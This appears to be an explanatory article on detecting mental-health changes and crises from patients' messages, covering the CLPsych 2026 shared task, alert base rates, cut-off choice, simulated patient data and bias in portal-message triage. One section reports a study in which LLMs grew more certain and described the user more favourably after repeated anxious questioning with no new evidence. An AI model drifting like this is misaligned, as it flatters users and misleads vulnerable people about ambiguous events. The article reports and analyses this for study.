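Averages over three weeks smooth out sudden changes, which may be the ones a clinic most needs to know about. The CLPsych workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology runs competitions on detecting such changes. *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, in which teams received Reddit users' posts in chronological order.

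Annotators had marked the feelings, behaviours, thoughts and desires in each post and sorted them into adaptive states, which help a person cope, and maladaptive ones. They rated how strongly each kind was present from 1 to 5. The software then had to find two kinds of change. A switch is a sudden change in well-being between two consecutive posts, and *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina, 2026) specifies that the well-being score has to change by more than 2 points. An escalation is a gradual intensification of mood over several posts. On a ten-point well-being scale, a drop straight from 7 to 4 would be a switch, while a decline from 7 to 6 to 5 to 4 might be an escalation. The two posts in a switch could be an hour or a month apart, because they only have to be consecutive.

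The teams' scores were macro F1 scores, averaged over the labels. For one label,

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose software finds 8 of 10 escalations with 2 false alarms, and 1 of 4 switches with 1 false alarm. Its F1 is 0.80 for escalations and 0.33 for switches, so their average, the macro F1, is 0.57. Calculating a single F1 from the combined hits and errors would give a higher score, 0.69.

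Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, came fourth with a combined score of 0.572, the same as the organisers' best baseline. They used LLMs to label each post, then trained simple classifiers to look for changes in the labels across neighbouring posts. Escalations were consistently easier to find than switches, but the escalation classifier could also use later posts, which a real-time system wouldn't have. Buyanov and colleagues scored 0.372, placing fifteenth of 18, and did about half as well on switches as on escalations. They suggest that a gradual mood change shows clearly in word choice, while a switch depends on a well-being score that isn't in the software's input.

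More data would probably help more than bigger models. In *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had about 500 training examples. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.49, probably because the larger one memorised too much of such a small dataset. Combining five versions of the smaller model raised the score to 0.55.

The test set is too small for such differences to mean much. It contained posts from only 10 people, and the training set from 30. Part of the combined score is an average of F1 scores calculated separately for each person. If the software finds one person's only switch instead of missing it, the average for switches rises by 0.1. If the final score is a plain average of the four underlying figures, that one post adds at least 0.025, which is more than the gap between 0.55 and 0.572.

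The annotators also worked from the posts alone, so even a perfect score would show only that software matches the judgments of careful readers. In *Who We Are, Where We Are*, Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2026), who entered the 2025 competition, question how reliably anyone can infer a person's state from language.

The 2026 competition also asked teams for patterns of deterioration or improvement that recur across people. Such patterns would be valuable to a clinic because software could look for a known sequence instead of any departure from the average. Human judges rated the teams' proposed patterns. Hwang's team scored 0.73 for improvement but only 0.23 for deterioration. The patterns from Ziaei Bideh's team scored zero both for how well the cited posts supported them and for how often they recurred.

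### When the line misleads

A patient who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest, changed clinics or gone into hospital. Software that carries the last score forward shows the same flat line in every case. Studies tend to leave out patients who stop writing. Abdou and colleagues included only clients who had completed at least three questionnaires over at least six weeks, so their results don't cover people who quit in the second week.

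Brief messages can disappear from the data too. About 7% of the Talkspace messages had no verb and 9% had no pronoun, and the researchers dropped these to keep the comparison between word counts and the LLM fair. A client who goes from long paragraphs to "Not great" would therefore contribute less data just when a therapist should be paying attention. A working system should also record the gaps between messages. Ten days without a message mean something different for a client who normally writes every other day than for one who writes twice a year.

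**Irregular messaging.** Suppose a patient sends 12 short, desperate messages in one evening, each scoring 1.5, and one message on each of three other days, each scoring 4. The average over the 15 messages is 2.0, but if the software averages within each day first, the result is 3.4. Both are correct, but when every message counts equally, as in the Talkspace study, a change in how often the patient writes can look like a change in mood. The evening of 12 messages is also important in itself, and both averages hide it, so the software should report the number of messages alongside the tone.

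**Regression to the mean.** People often ask for help when they feel at their worst, and after an unusually bad day the next one tends to be better whatever anybody does. The expected size of the rebound depends on r, the correlation between one score and the next:

expected next score = usual score + r × (this score − usual score)

If a patient's usual tone is 3.0, today's message scores 1.8 and r is 0.4, the next message should score about 2.5. If a clinic enrols everyone who scores below 2 in a programme, their tone will improve even if the programme does nothing. To find out how much of the improvement is due to the programme, the clinic needs a comparison group of similar patients who didn't take part.

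Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measured how users' tone changed within single conversations in which they sought advice, coaching, counselling or company from the company's chatbot. In conversations with at least six user messages, an LLM rated the tone of the first three and last three from −1 to +1. On average, people ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic warned that it had measured the language people expressed, not their emotional states, and that it could not claim any lasting benefit. It also noted that users may describe a problem in their first messages and then discuss it in more neutral terms, which would raise the scores even if nobody felt better. The analysis also excluded people who gave up after two or three messages.

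The scoring details give more reason for caution. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) shows that the most common result was no change. The instructions told the model to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. That rule may be reasonable for studying tone across thousands of conversations, but in a clinic, a suicidal patient who wrote that sentence near the end of a conversation would count as having improved.

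A patient's scores can shift when the topic or recipient changes, even if their condition doesn't. The LLM reasonably gave a high distance score to one of the Talkspace paraphrases, about a lawyer and an accountant who were puzzled by a transaction, but the score reflects the subject. A client who spent three weeks writing about the sale of a house would seem to be gaining perspective. Likewise, a patient whose messages move from a trusted nurse to the billing office will probably sound more irritable. Software can reduce the problem by comparing messages only with earlier ones on similar topics to the same recipient, although this leaves even fewer messages to average. When a patient gets a new therapist, it is safer to start a new baseline.

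A patient's routine thanks can make a conversation look like a recovery. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares real counselling conversations with ones written by LLMs, and counts a help-seeker's message as "recovered" if its emotion label is gratitude, hope or another positive emotion. Gratitude was the second most common label for help-seekers in the real conversations, and about half of the overall fall in distress came in the last fifth of the conversation. Some of that fall is presumably relief, and some of it is people saying thank you and goodbye.

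In longer treatment, clients may also pick up their therapist's way of talking. In the Talkspace data, clients' distancing statistically accounted for about 6.7% of the link between therapists' encouragement and symptoms. Clients may have learned to see their problems differently, or some may have learned which phrases their therapist liked. Their messages would look the same either way, so the clinic still needs the questionnaire.

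### Why simulated conversations are a poor substitute

Real records that follow people over time are scarce and private, so developers are tempted to have LLMs write conversations for training and testing. Hwang's team suggests generating posts for the rarest categories in the CLPsych data, but warns that these could misrepresent people's experience and wants clinical experts to check them.

Gong and colleagues studied how emotions develop in ten collections of counselling conversations. ESConv, the only collection made up entirely of real conversations, contains 1,300 chats between people seeking support and trained peer supporters. The table compares ESConv with four collections written by LLMs. The second column shows the average share of a help-seeker's messages that differed in tone from their previous one.

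| Collection | Tone changed | Tone never changed | Ended positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (real) | 39% | 1% of chats | 67% |
| SimPsyDial | 33% | 2% | 84% |
| CACTUS | 21% | 4% | 78% |
| PsychEval | 51% | 0% | 48% |
| Dual Agent | 12% | 44% | 20% |

Some simulated patients get better too reliably, some stay miserable and others change mood constantly, largely because of their prompts. PsychEval, for example, uses prompts that tell simulated patients not to change emotion in a steady, linear way. Real help-seekers first reached a positive state a little after the middle of the conversation, on average, and were positive in only about half of their messages after that. A model trained on conversations with steadier improvement could easily mistake an ordinary setback for an alarming one.

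When the researchers told GPT-4o how recovery usually unfolds, its simulated chats became more like the real ones, with positive endings rising from 53% to 58% and recovery starting later. But the instructions barely changed the link between a counsellor's response and the help-seeker's next emotional state, which was weak in the real chats and at least three times weaker in the simulated ones. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did little better. An LLM assigned all the emotion labels, and ESConv comes from peer support, so the figures may differ for patients and therapists.

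Simulated questionnaire answers are also unreliable. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four inexpensive LLMs answer the PHQ-8 28,800 times as people from 120 demographic groups. Nearly all the answers with raised scores made clinical sense individually, but 18.2% of the simulated people reached the usual threshold for treatment, against 7.5% of US adults. When a model answered the same prompt twice, about a third of the simulated patients moved to a different severity category. A developer who tested a monitoring tool on such patients would see changes in severity even when nothing about the patient had changed.

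### When the software's judgement drifts

A chatbot's judgement can also change when it talks to the same person for weeks. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, using MentalLoom, a set of 604 invented accounts of ambiguous social events. In one, a friend offers a concert ticket, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. Eight LLMs explained the other person's behaviour. The simulated user then asked three more times, sounding more unsettled but adding no new facts about the event.

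In the first round, the models presented 94% of their explanations only as possibilities and favoured 2% as likely. By the last round, these shares were 61% and 34%. The models stated about 5% with high certainty in both rounds. Some of the shift came from the wording, since the first prompt asked for a list of possible explanations and the later ones asked what the model thought.

In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, the researchers asked the models the final question without the earlier rounds. Answers given after the full conversation were more certain and described the user more favorably, although the evidence was the same. The models differed widely. DeepSeek-V3.1's share of high-certainty explanations rose from 2% to 18%, or to 27% if the user had mentioned symptoms of social anxiety. When the user had mentioned no symptoms, six of the eight models ended below 3%.

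MentalLoom studies interpretations of social events, not diagnosis, and does not show that a chatbot becomes more certain over time that its user is depressed. But a developer can easily guard against that possibility by scoring each period in a new session with the same instructions. That session can include the patient's earlier messages, because they are evidence, and should exclude the model's earlier replies and scores.

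## Turning a score into an alert

An alert reduces a score to a yes or a no. If the score is above a cut-off, the software interrupts a nurse or moves the message up the queue, and otherwise it does nothing. A score can differ reliably between two groups of patients and still make a poor alert, as a study of suicide risk at the Mayo Clinic shows.

### Portal messages before a suicide-related event

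Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events*, collected portal messages that Mayo patients in eight counties wrote between January 2013 and October 2017. They found 420 messages whose writers, within 30 days, died by suicide or went to a hospital or emergency department for depression, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. They then drew another 420 at random from the remaining messages. Their software is now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

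The term "suicide-related event" is broader than it sounds. Of the 420 messages, 7 came from 3 patients who died, 56 came from 23 patients who attempted suicide, and 357 came from 126 patients who needed hospital or emergency care for depression or suicidal thoughts without an attempt. A model trained on these messages therefore learns mostly to predict the need for such care.

The researchers scored tone with sentimentr, the word-list package. The average was +0.02 before an event and +0.06 otherwise, a difference far too large to be chance with this many messages. But scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.16, so the effect size, which is the difference in standard deviations, is small:

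effect size = (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ 0.16 = 0.25

If the scores follow a bell curve in both groups, this gives the AUC that tone alone would achieve:

AUC = Φ(0.25 ÷ √2) = 0.57

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula divides by √2 because the gap between two random scores varies more than a single score does. A random message from before an event would sound gloomier than a random ordinary message 57% of the time. A tone alert that flagged 31% of ordinary messages would catch only about 40% of those sent before an event.

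Message length separated the groups almost as well. Messages before an event averaged 81 words, compared with 67 for the others, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Only 15 of the 420 messages contained "suicide" or a related word, so a keyword search would have missed 96% of them.

The full models used 550 word stems as well as tone, length and punctuation. Tone ranked among the top three features in all four models, but the best model, a neural network, reached an AUC of only 0.71, with 56% sensitivity and 69% specificity. Bhandarkar and colleagues consider this comparable to suicide questionnaires in common use, citing AUCs of 0.59 and 0.65. Those figures come from other studies, one of which predicted deaths within a year, so the comparison is loose.

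Even 0.71 may be too high. The 420 messages came from about 152 patients, nearly three each, and the researchers split them by message rather than by patient, with 80% in the training set. They acknowledge that they did not control for several messages from one person. If a patient has three messages in the sample and one is in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set (1 − 0.2²). The model could then do well by recognising the name of an unusual drug or a favourite phrase. The published figures don't show how much this helped. Putting all of a patient's messages in the same set prevents it.

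### From 64% to 0.2%

In the Mayo test, 64% of the model's flags were right. The test set had 168 messages, half of them from before an event. The model flagged 47 of those 84 and 26 of the other 84, so 47 of its 73 flags were correct. No clinic has an inbox like that. The positive predictive value for any other base rate follows from the sensitivity and specificity:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

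Suppose 1 message in 1,000 comes before an event. Among 100,000 messages, 100 come before an event, and the model flags 56 of them. It also flags 31% of the other 99,900, which is 30,969 messages. Only 56 of the 31,025 flags are correct, or about 0.2%.

| Share of messages that precede an event | Positive predictive value | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the study's sample) | 64% | 0.6 |
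| 10% | 17% | 5 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 55 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 553 |

The model is equally good in every row. A flag multiplies the odds of an event by 0.56 ÷ 0.31, or 1.8, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.8 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 1.8 to 999. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is a quick way to judge whether an alert is worth having.

A stricter cut-off would not fix this model. If its scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages would catch only about 6% of messages sent before an event. If 1 in 1,000 messages came before an event, the clinic would still get about 160 false alerts for each true one.

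### An alert that worked on rare messages

Alerts can be useful even when the events they detect are rare. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes an alert system that ran in October 2022 at Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online. A filter picked out messages containing any of 275 phrases, such as "hopelessness", and a simple statistical model then scored them. The system posted high-scoring messages to a channel that crisis specialists watched. Staff continued to read the other messages as usual.

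Patients sent 102,471 messages that month, and about 0.5% of them were crisis messages. The system flagged roughly 780 messages, or 25 a day, and 66% of the flags were correct. It wrongly flagged about 0.3% of ordinary messages, compared with 31% for the Mayo model. The system's likelihood ratio was above 350.

Cerebral's model did so much better largely because its task was easier. The Mayo model had to predict what would happen over the next 30 days, while Cerebral's had to recognise whether a message needed a specialist's attention, and a message such as "I want to end it now" contains the evidence for that. Specialists also counted ambiguous messages such as "I'm so depressed" as crises, which made a flag more likely to be correct.

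The reported sensitivity of 97.5% is less certain. In one place the paper gives the number of crisis messages that the phrase filter missed as 4, and in another as 28, which would put the whole system's sensitivity at about 97% or 93%, respectively. The researchers also assumed that an unflagged message was not a crisis unless staff found it in the usual way, so a crisis that nobody noticed counted as a correct decision by the software.

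Before the launch, the system had scored much worse on 481 older messages, a third of which were crises. Its specificity was 12% and its positive predictive value 35%. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to their sample, in which every message contained a crisis phrase and to which they had added messages that patients wrote in the week before a known crisis. One ordinary message from such a week read, "I want nothing. I used to want things", which is much harder to classify than a thank-you.

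So a test sample with a high proportion of cases can make a system look better than it is, as happened at Mayo, or worse. The formula above corrects for a different base rate, but not for ordinary messages that are unusually hard or easy to classify. To find out how an alert will perform, a clinic has to run it silently on every message for a few weeks and check the results.

### Depression flagged 660 days early

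In *Leveraging Large Language Models and Patient Portal Messages for Early Identification*, a preprint from Stanford, two small LLMs screened the messages of 2,314 patients with cardiovascular disease for depression. Llama 3.1 8B performed better, with a sensitivity of 83.6% and a positive predictive value of 51.2%. On average, it flagged depression 660 days before the first recorded diagnosis. MedGemma 4B had a sensitivity of 71%.

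The researchers selected only patients who later received a diagnosis of depression, so none of the 2,314 could be a false positive in the usual sense. The abstract reports the 51.2% without defining a false positive. The researchers may have judged individual messages or counted flags that came too early, but neither method would measure how the software performs when it screens heart patients in general.

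That group is much larger. According to the preprint, there were 115,156 patients with cardiovascular disease, 23% of whom also had depression. If the software screened all of them, it would have to leave about 76% of the patients without depression unflagged over several years of messages for half of its flags to be right. Only a study that includes patients without depression can measure whether it does.

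The 660 days are also hard to interpret. The typical patient had 1,746 days between the two diagnoses, and a flag on a random day in that period would come, on average, 873 days before the end. If software flags a patient several times at random, the first flag comes earlier still:

average lead time of the first flag = 1,746 × n ÷ (n + 1)

With two random flags (n = 2), the average lead time is 1,164 days, and with four it is 1,397. Software that flagged messages at random could therefore appear to detect depression years in advance, so the lead time alone is no evidence that the LLM did better than chance. The calculation doesn't show that the LLM flagged messages at random, since patients don't write at random times and may write more as they get worse.

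Repeated chances to flag a patient also raise the apparent sensitivity. If software wrongly flags 5% of messages at random, it will flag 40% of patients who send 10 messages at least once, 64% of those who send 20 and 87% of those who send 40. Even a correct flag may refer to a different episode from the one diagnosed later. A patient could be low for a month after a heart attack, recover, and develop depression two years later.

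A fair test needs patients who never develop depression, with similar numbers of messages over a similar period. It should also count a flag as correct only if it comes within a set time before the diagnosis. Kim, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Centered, Graph-Augmented Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Passive Surveillance for Early Stroke Risk Detection*, did both in a study of stroke among Stanford patients with diabetes. They used messages from 4,465 patients who later had a stroke and 1,947 controls, and tested windows from 3 to 90 days.

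Sensitivity was 35% to 42% with a 14-day window and 63% to 72% with a 90-day window. Part of the gain probably comes from having more messages to flag, since patients averaged 4.6 messages in the 90-day test and 2.1 in the 14-day test. More messages should also have produced more false alerts, but the researchers reported none in any window, for a positive predictive value of 100%.

The system flagged between 16% and 35% of patients, depending on the window. If every flag was correct, about half of the patients in the test must have had a stroke. Suppose that 200 of the 405 patients in the 90-day test were controls. Even with no false alerts among them, the true false-alert rate could be as high as about 1.5%. If 0.5% of patients with diabetes had a stroke in a given 90 days, a false-alert rate of 1.5% would lower the positive predictive value to about 19%.

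Some false alerts are likely because the high-risk list includes blood pressure management, colds, vaccinations and muscle pain, which many older people with diabetes write about. The groups were also not perfectly matched by age, since 99.5% of the controls were 65 or older, compared with 84% of the stroke patients. Kim and colleagues tested the system on new patients but not at another institution.

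### What the wording adds to the record

Hospitals already have records of their patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and recent emergency visits. Software that reads patients' messages has to add useful information to those records, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from cancer patients.

van Buchem, de Hond and colleagues (2024), in *Applying natural language processing to patient messages to identify depression concerns*, had seven health professionals label 6,600 messages to the Stanford Cancer Center as concerning for depression or not. Half of the messages were random, and the researchers chose the other half to include as many worrying words as possible. The labels were shaky. On 100 messages that all seven people read, their agreement, corrected for chance as kappa is, was only 0.38.

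The test set had 907 messages, of which 90 (10%) were concerning. A BERT model with extra training on a million posts from a depression forum flagged 200 messages. It caught 74% of the concerning ones, and 33% of its flags were correct. The paper's results give its AUC as 0.88, but the abstract gives 0.86 for this model and 0.88 for the ordinary BERT model. If only 1% of messages in a real inbox were concerning, about 4% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The true figure might be higher, because a random inbox has a smaller share of messages that sound worrying but aren't than this test set does.

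Patients who sent a flagged message were more likely to receive a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant or a mental health referral over the following year. They were also more likely to have had one of these already, so the model may partly have been identifying patients whose depression the clinic knew about. The researchers conclude that the model can classify messages but may not predict depression well.

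de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, tested this directly. They took 16,159 patients who were starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy, none with a depression diagnosis in the previous year, and tried to predict who would receive one within a month. That happened to 437 of them, or 2.7%.

| Information the model used | AUC |
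|---|---|
| Medical record | 0.74 |
| Medical record and scores for the wording of messages | 0.74 |
| Scores for the wording of messages | 0.54 |
| Clinicians' notes | 0.50 |

The wording of the messages added nothing measurable once the model had the patient's record, which included diagnoses, prescriptions, the number of messages sent in the past month and whether any were sent at night. The comparison doesn't show whether wording would help a model that had only the diagnoses and prescriptions.

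Most of these patients had sent no messages in the month before treatment. Only 29% of those who were later diagnosed had sent one, and 25% of the others had. Even software that read those messages perfectly would have to give all the patients without messages the same score, so its AUC could not exceed about 0.73. The actual limit was lower, because the researchers left out messages under 30 words and several routine kinds. A message score might do better in text-based therapy, where nearly everyone writes often.

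Counting messages takes much less work than reading them, and it may be useful by itself. Hassan's *Improving Emergency Department Visit Risk Prediction* describes adding the frequency of patients' messages to a model that Stanford already uses to predict emergency visits. The AUC rose to 0.83, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the abstract doesn't give the earlier value. The study left the content of the messages to future work. A builder should test a system with the record alone, then add message counts, and then wording. If wording doesn't improve the predictions, the clinic can avoid processing private text.

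### How often chatbot users show signs of suicidal planning

Chatbot companies have the same base-rate problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate for messages, which also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, was 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. For possible psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

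Suppose a detector caught 90% of the messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and correctly ignored 99% of the others. In a million messages, it would find 450 of the 500 that show such signs and wrongly flag 9,995 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. A footnote in OpenAI's post makes the same point about rare diseases, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

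The prevalence estimates have this weakness too. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 ordinary messages would report a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had written about suicide. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers a lot and that its estimates may change significantly. According to Epocrates (2026), a study of mental health discussions in public AI conversations, published in JAMA Network Open in August 2026, called for standardised reporting so that outsiders could compare chatbots.

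In OpenAI's post, clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. The post has no agreement figure for labels on users' messages, such as whether a message showed signs of suicidal planning, so the 71% to 77% range is not a check on these estimates.

### Setting the cut-off

Suppose software estimates that a message has a probability p of being a crisis. Missing a crisis costs M, and a false alert costs F, in whatever unit the clinic likes. If staff ignore the message, the expected cost is p × M. If they review it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Reviewing is the better choice when

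p > F ÷ (F + M)

A team at Cerebral asked six colleagues, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false alerts they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, they settled on 20, which gives a cut-off of 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The survey did not include patients, who might have chosen a higher number.

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of messages scored at 5% really are crises. A model trained on a sample rich in cases usually scores live messages too high, and Cerebral's did so for much of its range. The paper also reports a cut-off of 0.01, not 0.048, and a typical score of 0.019 for non-crisis messages in the live month. That cut-off and that typical score can't both describe the system as it ran, because a cut-off of 0.01 would have flagged more than half of the ordinary messages that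 reached the model. A builder should therefore copy the method but not the cut-off, and should check calibration on a random sample of live messages.

The harm from a miss also depends on what happens to messages the software doesn't flag. At Cerebral, staff still read them, so a miss meant a longer wait. In a clinic that stopped reading unflagged messages, a miss could mean nobody ever saw the message, and M would be much larger.

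De Hond and colleagues' record-only model shows how the choice of cut-off affects the workload. Their test set had 5,387 cancer patients, 156 of whom were diagnosed with depression within a month.

| Cut-off | Patients flagged | Diagnosed patients among them | Positive predictive value | Net gain | Net gain from flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,524 | 140 | 4% | 106 | 103 |
| 3% | 1,417 | 98 | 7% | 57 | −6 |
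| 10% | 174 | 29 | 17% | 13 | −425 |

The net gain is the number of diagnosed patients found, minus a penalty for false alerts. A clinic that chooses a cut-off of 3% is willing to accept 97 false alerts for every 3 cases found, or about 32 per case, so each false alert subtracts 1/32 of a case. At that cut-off, the model finds 98 cases and raises 1,319 false alerts, which subtract 41 cases and leave a net gain of 57. Researchers usually divide the net gain by the number of patients to get the net benefit, which here is 57 ÷ 5,387, or 0.01. At a cut-off of 1%, the model barely improves on flagging everyone, so a clinic that prefers that cut-off would do about as well by sending every patient a PHQ-9.

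Staff may not have time for the cut-off that the costs suggest. Suppose the cancer centre sees these 5,387 patients in a year and has time for 10 extra conversations a week. The 3% cut-off would require 27 a week and the 10% cut-off about 3. The centre could raise the cut-off until staff could keep up, but then it would ignore patients whom it had judged worth a call.

It is often better to add an inexpensive step, such as a questionnaire, between the flag and the call. The clinic could send one to all 1,417 patients above the 3% cut-off. If it identified 80% of those with depression and cleared 90% of the others, a nurse would have 210 people to ring, about four a week, instead of 1,417. About 78 of the 210 would have depression. Some patients won't fill in the form, and the clinic would have to decide whether to ring them anyway.

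A low positive predictive value is easier to accept when the response is cheap. The article *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of suicide prediction in US primary care. At a specificity of 95%, a programme of safety planning and phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more staff time, the threshold was 1.7%. The article also warns of alarm fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alerts stop responding to them.

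The Mayo model would not meet that standard. At the illustrative base rate, its positive predictive value was about 0.2%, and most of the events it was predicting were not suicide attempts. Staff would also have to follow up nearly a third of all messages. A false alert is much less of a burden when a chatbot only adds a helpline number to its reply.

The clinic should plan staffing around its busiest days, not its average workload, because the share of correct flags can vary widely from day to day. At Cerebral, it ranged from 48% to 85%. The clinic should also decide whether five flagged messages from one patient in an evening count as five alerts or one. A single alert listing all five saves the nurse time and shows that the patient has written five times.

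## When writing style is mistaken for clinical need

In many US practices, a patient's message to a doctor arrives in a shared inbox. Before any software scores it, a staff member, often a nurse or medical assistant, either replies or forwards it to the doctor. A clinic might well train triage software on records of these decisions, which would pass any bias in them to the software.

### Who gets a reply from their own doctor

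In August 2026, JAMA Network Open published a study of 3,619,390 message threads that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts health system, between 2021 and 2023. According to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages* (2026), 77.5% of the threads got a reply from the care team, but only 32.0% got one from the clinician the patient had written to. Black patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than White patients to get any reply, and 3.7 points less likely to get one from that clinician. According to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026), these comparisons adjusted for patients' other illnesses, previous use of care, when they sent the message, and the clinician and practice they wrote to. Similar gaps appeared for patients who were Hispanic, preferred a language other than English,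 had only a high school education, or were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

Earlier studies had similar findings. *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages* (Tang, Mishuris and colleagues, 2024) found that attending physicians were less likely to answer messages from Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than from similar White patients, while nurses were more likely to answer them. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) found that Black, Hispanic and Spanish-preferring patients were less likely to get a reply from anyone within one business day.

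Patients in these groups might ask for different things. Physicians at Mass General Brigham answered 51.6% of questions about diet or weight, but only 19.6% of requests for repeat prescriptions. So the researchers used software to sort about 990,000 English-language threads into 20 topics and measure the style of each thread, including its length, reading level, sentiment, polite words, question and exclamation marks, and greeting.

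They then used a decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups among the features on which the groups differ. In its simplest form, each feature accounts for this much:

points of the gap = (difference in how often the two groups' messages have the feature) × (points the feature adds to the chance of a reply)

Suppose 40% of White patients and 30% of Black patients open their messages with the doctor's name, and this greeting adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a reply. The greeting then accounts for 0.10 × 10, or 1 percentage point, of the gap in reply rates. The table shows how much of each real gap was associated with topic and how much with style.

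| Groups compared | Share of gap from topic | Share of gap from style |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 5.7% | 48.0% |
| Hispanic and White patients | Below zero | 34.9% |
| High school and college education | 12.7% | 60.5% |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 10.1% | 42.8% |

The intended clinician answers about 37 fewer of every 1,000 messages from Black patients than from similar White patients, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. About 18 of those 37 messages (48.0%) are associated with writing style, about 2 with topic, and about 17 with neither. For Hispanic patients, topic's share of the gap is negative because they wrote slightly more often about topics that clinicians tend to answer.

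Clinicians answered 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting, according to NBC Palm Springs' *How You Write a Message to Your Doctor Could Affect Who Responds* (2026). They answered 49.7% of messages of more than 200 words and 21.0% of those with 25 or fewer. Messages with question marks, exclamation marks or positive wording were also answered more often, while sad or frustrated messages were answered slightly less often.

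### Why the decomposition does not prove cause

A decomposition shows which features are associated with a gap, but some of them may reflect things nobody measured. Mitchell Tang, who led the study, told reporters that a long message may mean a more complicated problem. If so, a nurse who forwards it is right to do so. Sorting messages into 20 topics doesn't rule this out, since "blood pressure" covers both a slightly high reading and a very high one with a headache. Greetings are also ambiguous, because a patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years is more likely to write "Hi Susan", and the doctor is probably more likely to answer.

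Clinicians answered 26.8% of messages containing "please" and 33.8% of the others. Politeness itself presumably didn't lower the response rate, and people may say "please" mostly when they want a refill. This comparison is unadjusted, but the adjusted ones could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The researchers argue that a hidden cause is less likely because the pattern was similar across topics and patient groups. This similarity weakens some explanations, but not complexity, which could make messages longer in every topic.

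A reply from the intended clinician is also not always better, since a nurse can often handle a refill sooner. The study measured who replied but not whether the patient got the right care, and it missed replies by phone.

Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict which messages doctors answered, and uses the prediction to set priorities. Here are two invented messages about the same symptom:

> Dear Dr. Osei, I hope you're well! Since Tuesday my chest has felt tight whenever I climb the stairs. Should I be worried??

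> chest tight on stairs since tues

The model would rank the first message higher because doctors answered more messages like it in the past. It would do this whether the style caused those replies or was only correlated with them. Deleting race and insurance from the training data wouldn't help much, since the model can pick up much of the same pattern from length, greeting and punctuation. The researchers warn that AI trained on such data can carry the bias forward, Medical Economics reports. A model that learned the sentiment pattern in the study would move sad patients slightly down the queue, the opposite of what most clinics want from sentiment analysis.

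### Changing the tone of a message and little else

An LLM that follows written instructions doesn't need a clinic's past replies, but its decisions may still depend on a message's style. Researchers check this with a perturbation test, in which they rewrite a message without changing its clinical content and see whether the model's decision changes.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, ran such a test at MIT. They tested tone on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions, and on messages from a dataset of cancer cases. GPT-4o rewrote each text in two ways. The "colorful" version adds words such as "really" and "very", at most one or two per sentence, and the "uncertain" version adds hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". Other rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender.

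Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and five LLMs judged the cases. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient could manage at home, whether someone should see the patient in person, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other resource. The right answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original text. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

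GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases and the physicians on 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 points under the colorful rewrite. Only two of the benchmark's four datasets had tone rewrites, so the fairest comparison is within one of them. The table gives accuracy on the Reddit posts, averaged over the three questions.

| Reader | Original | Colorful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
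| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
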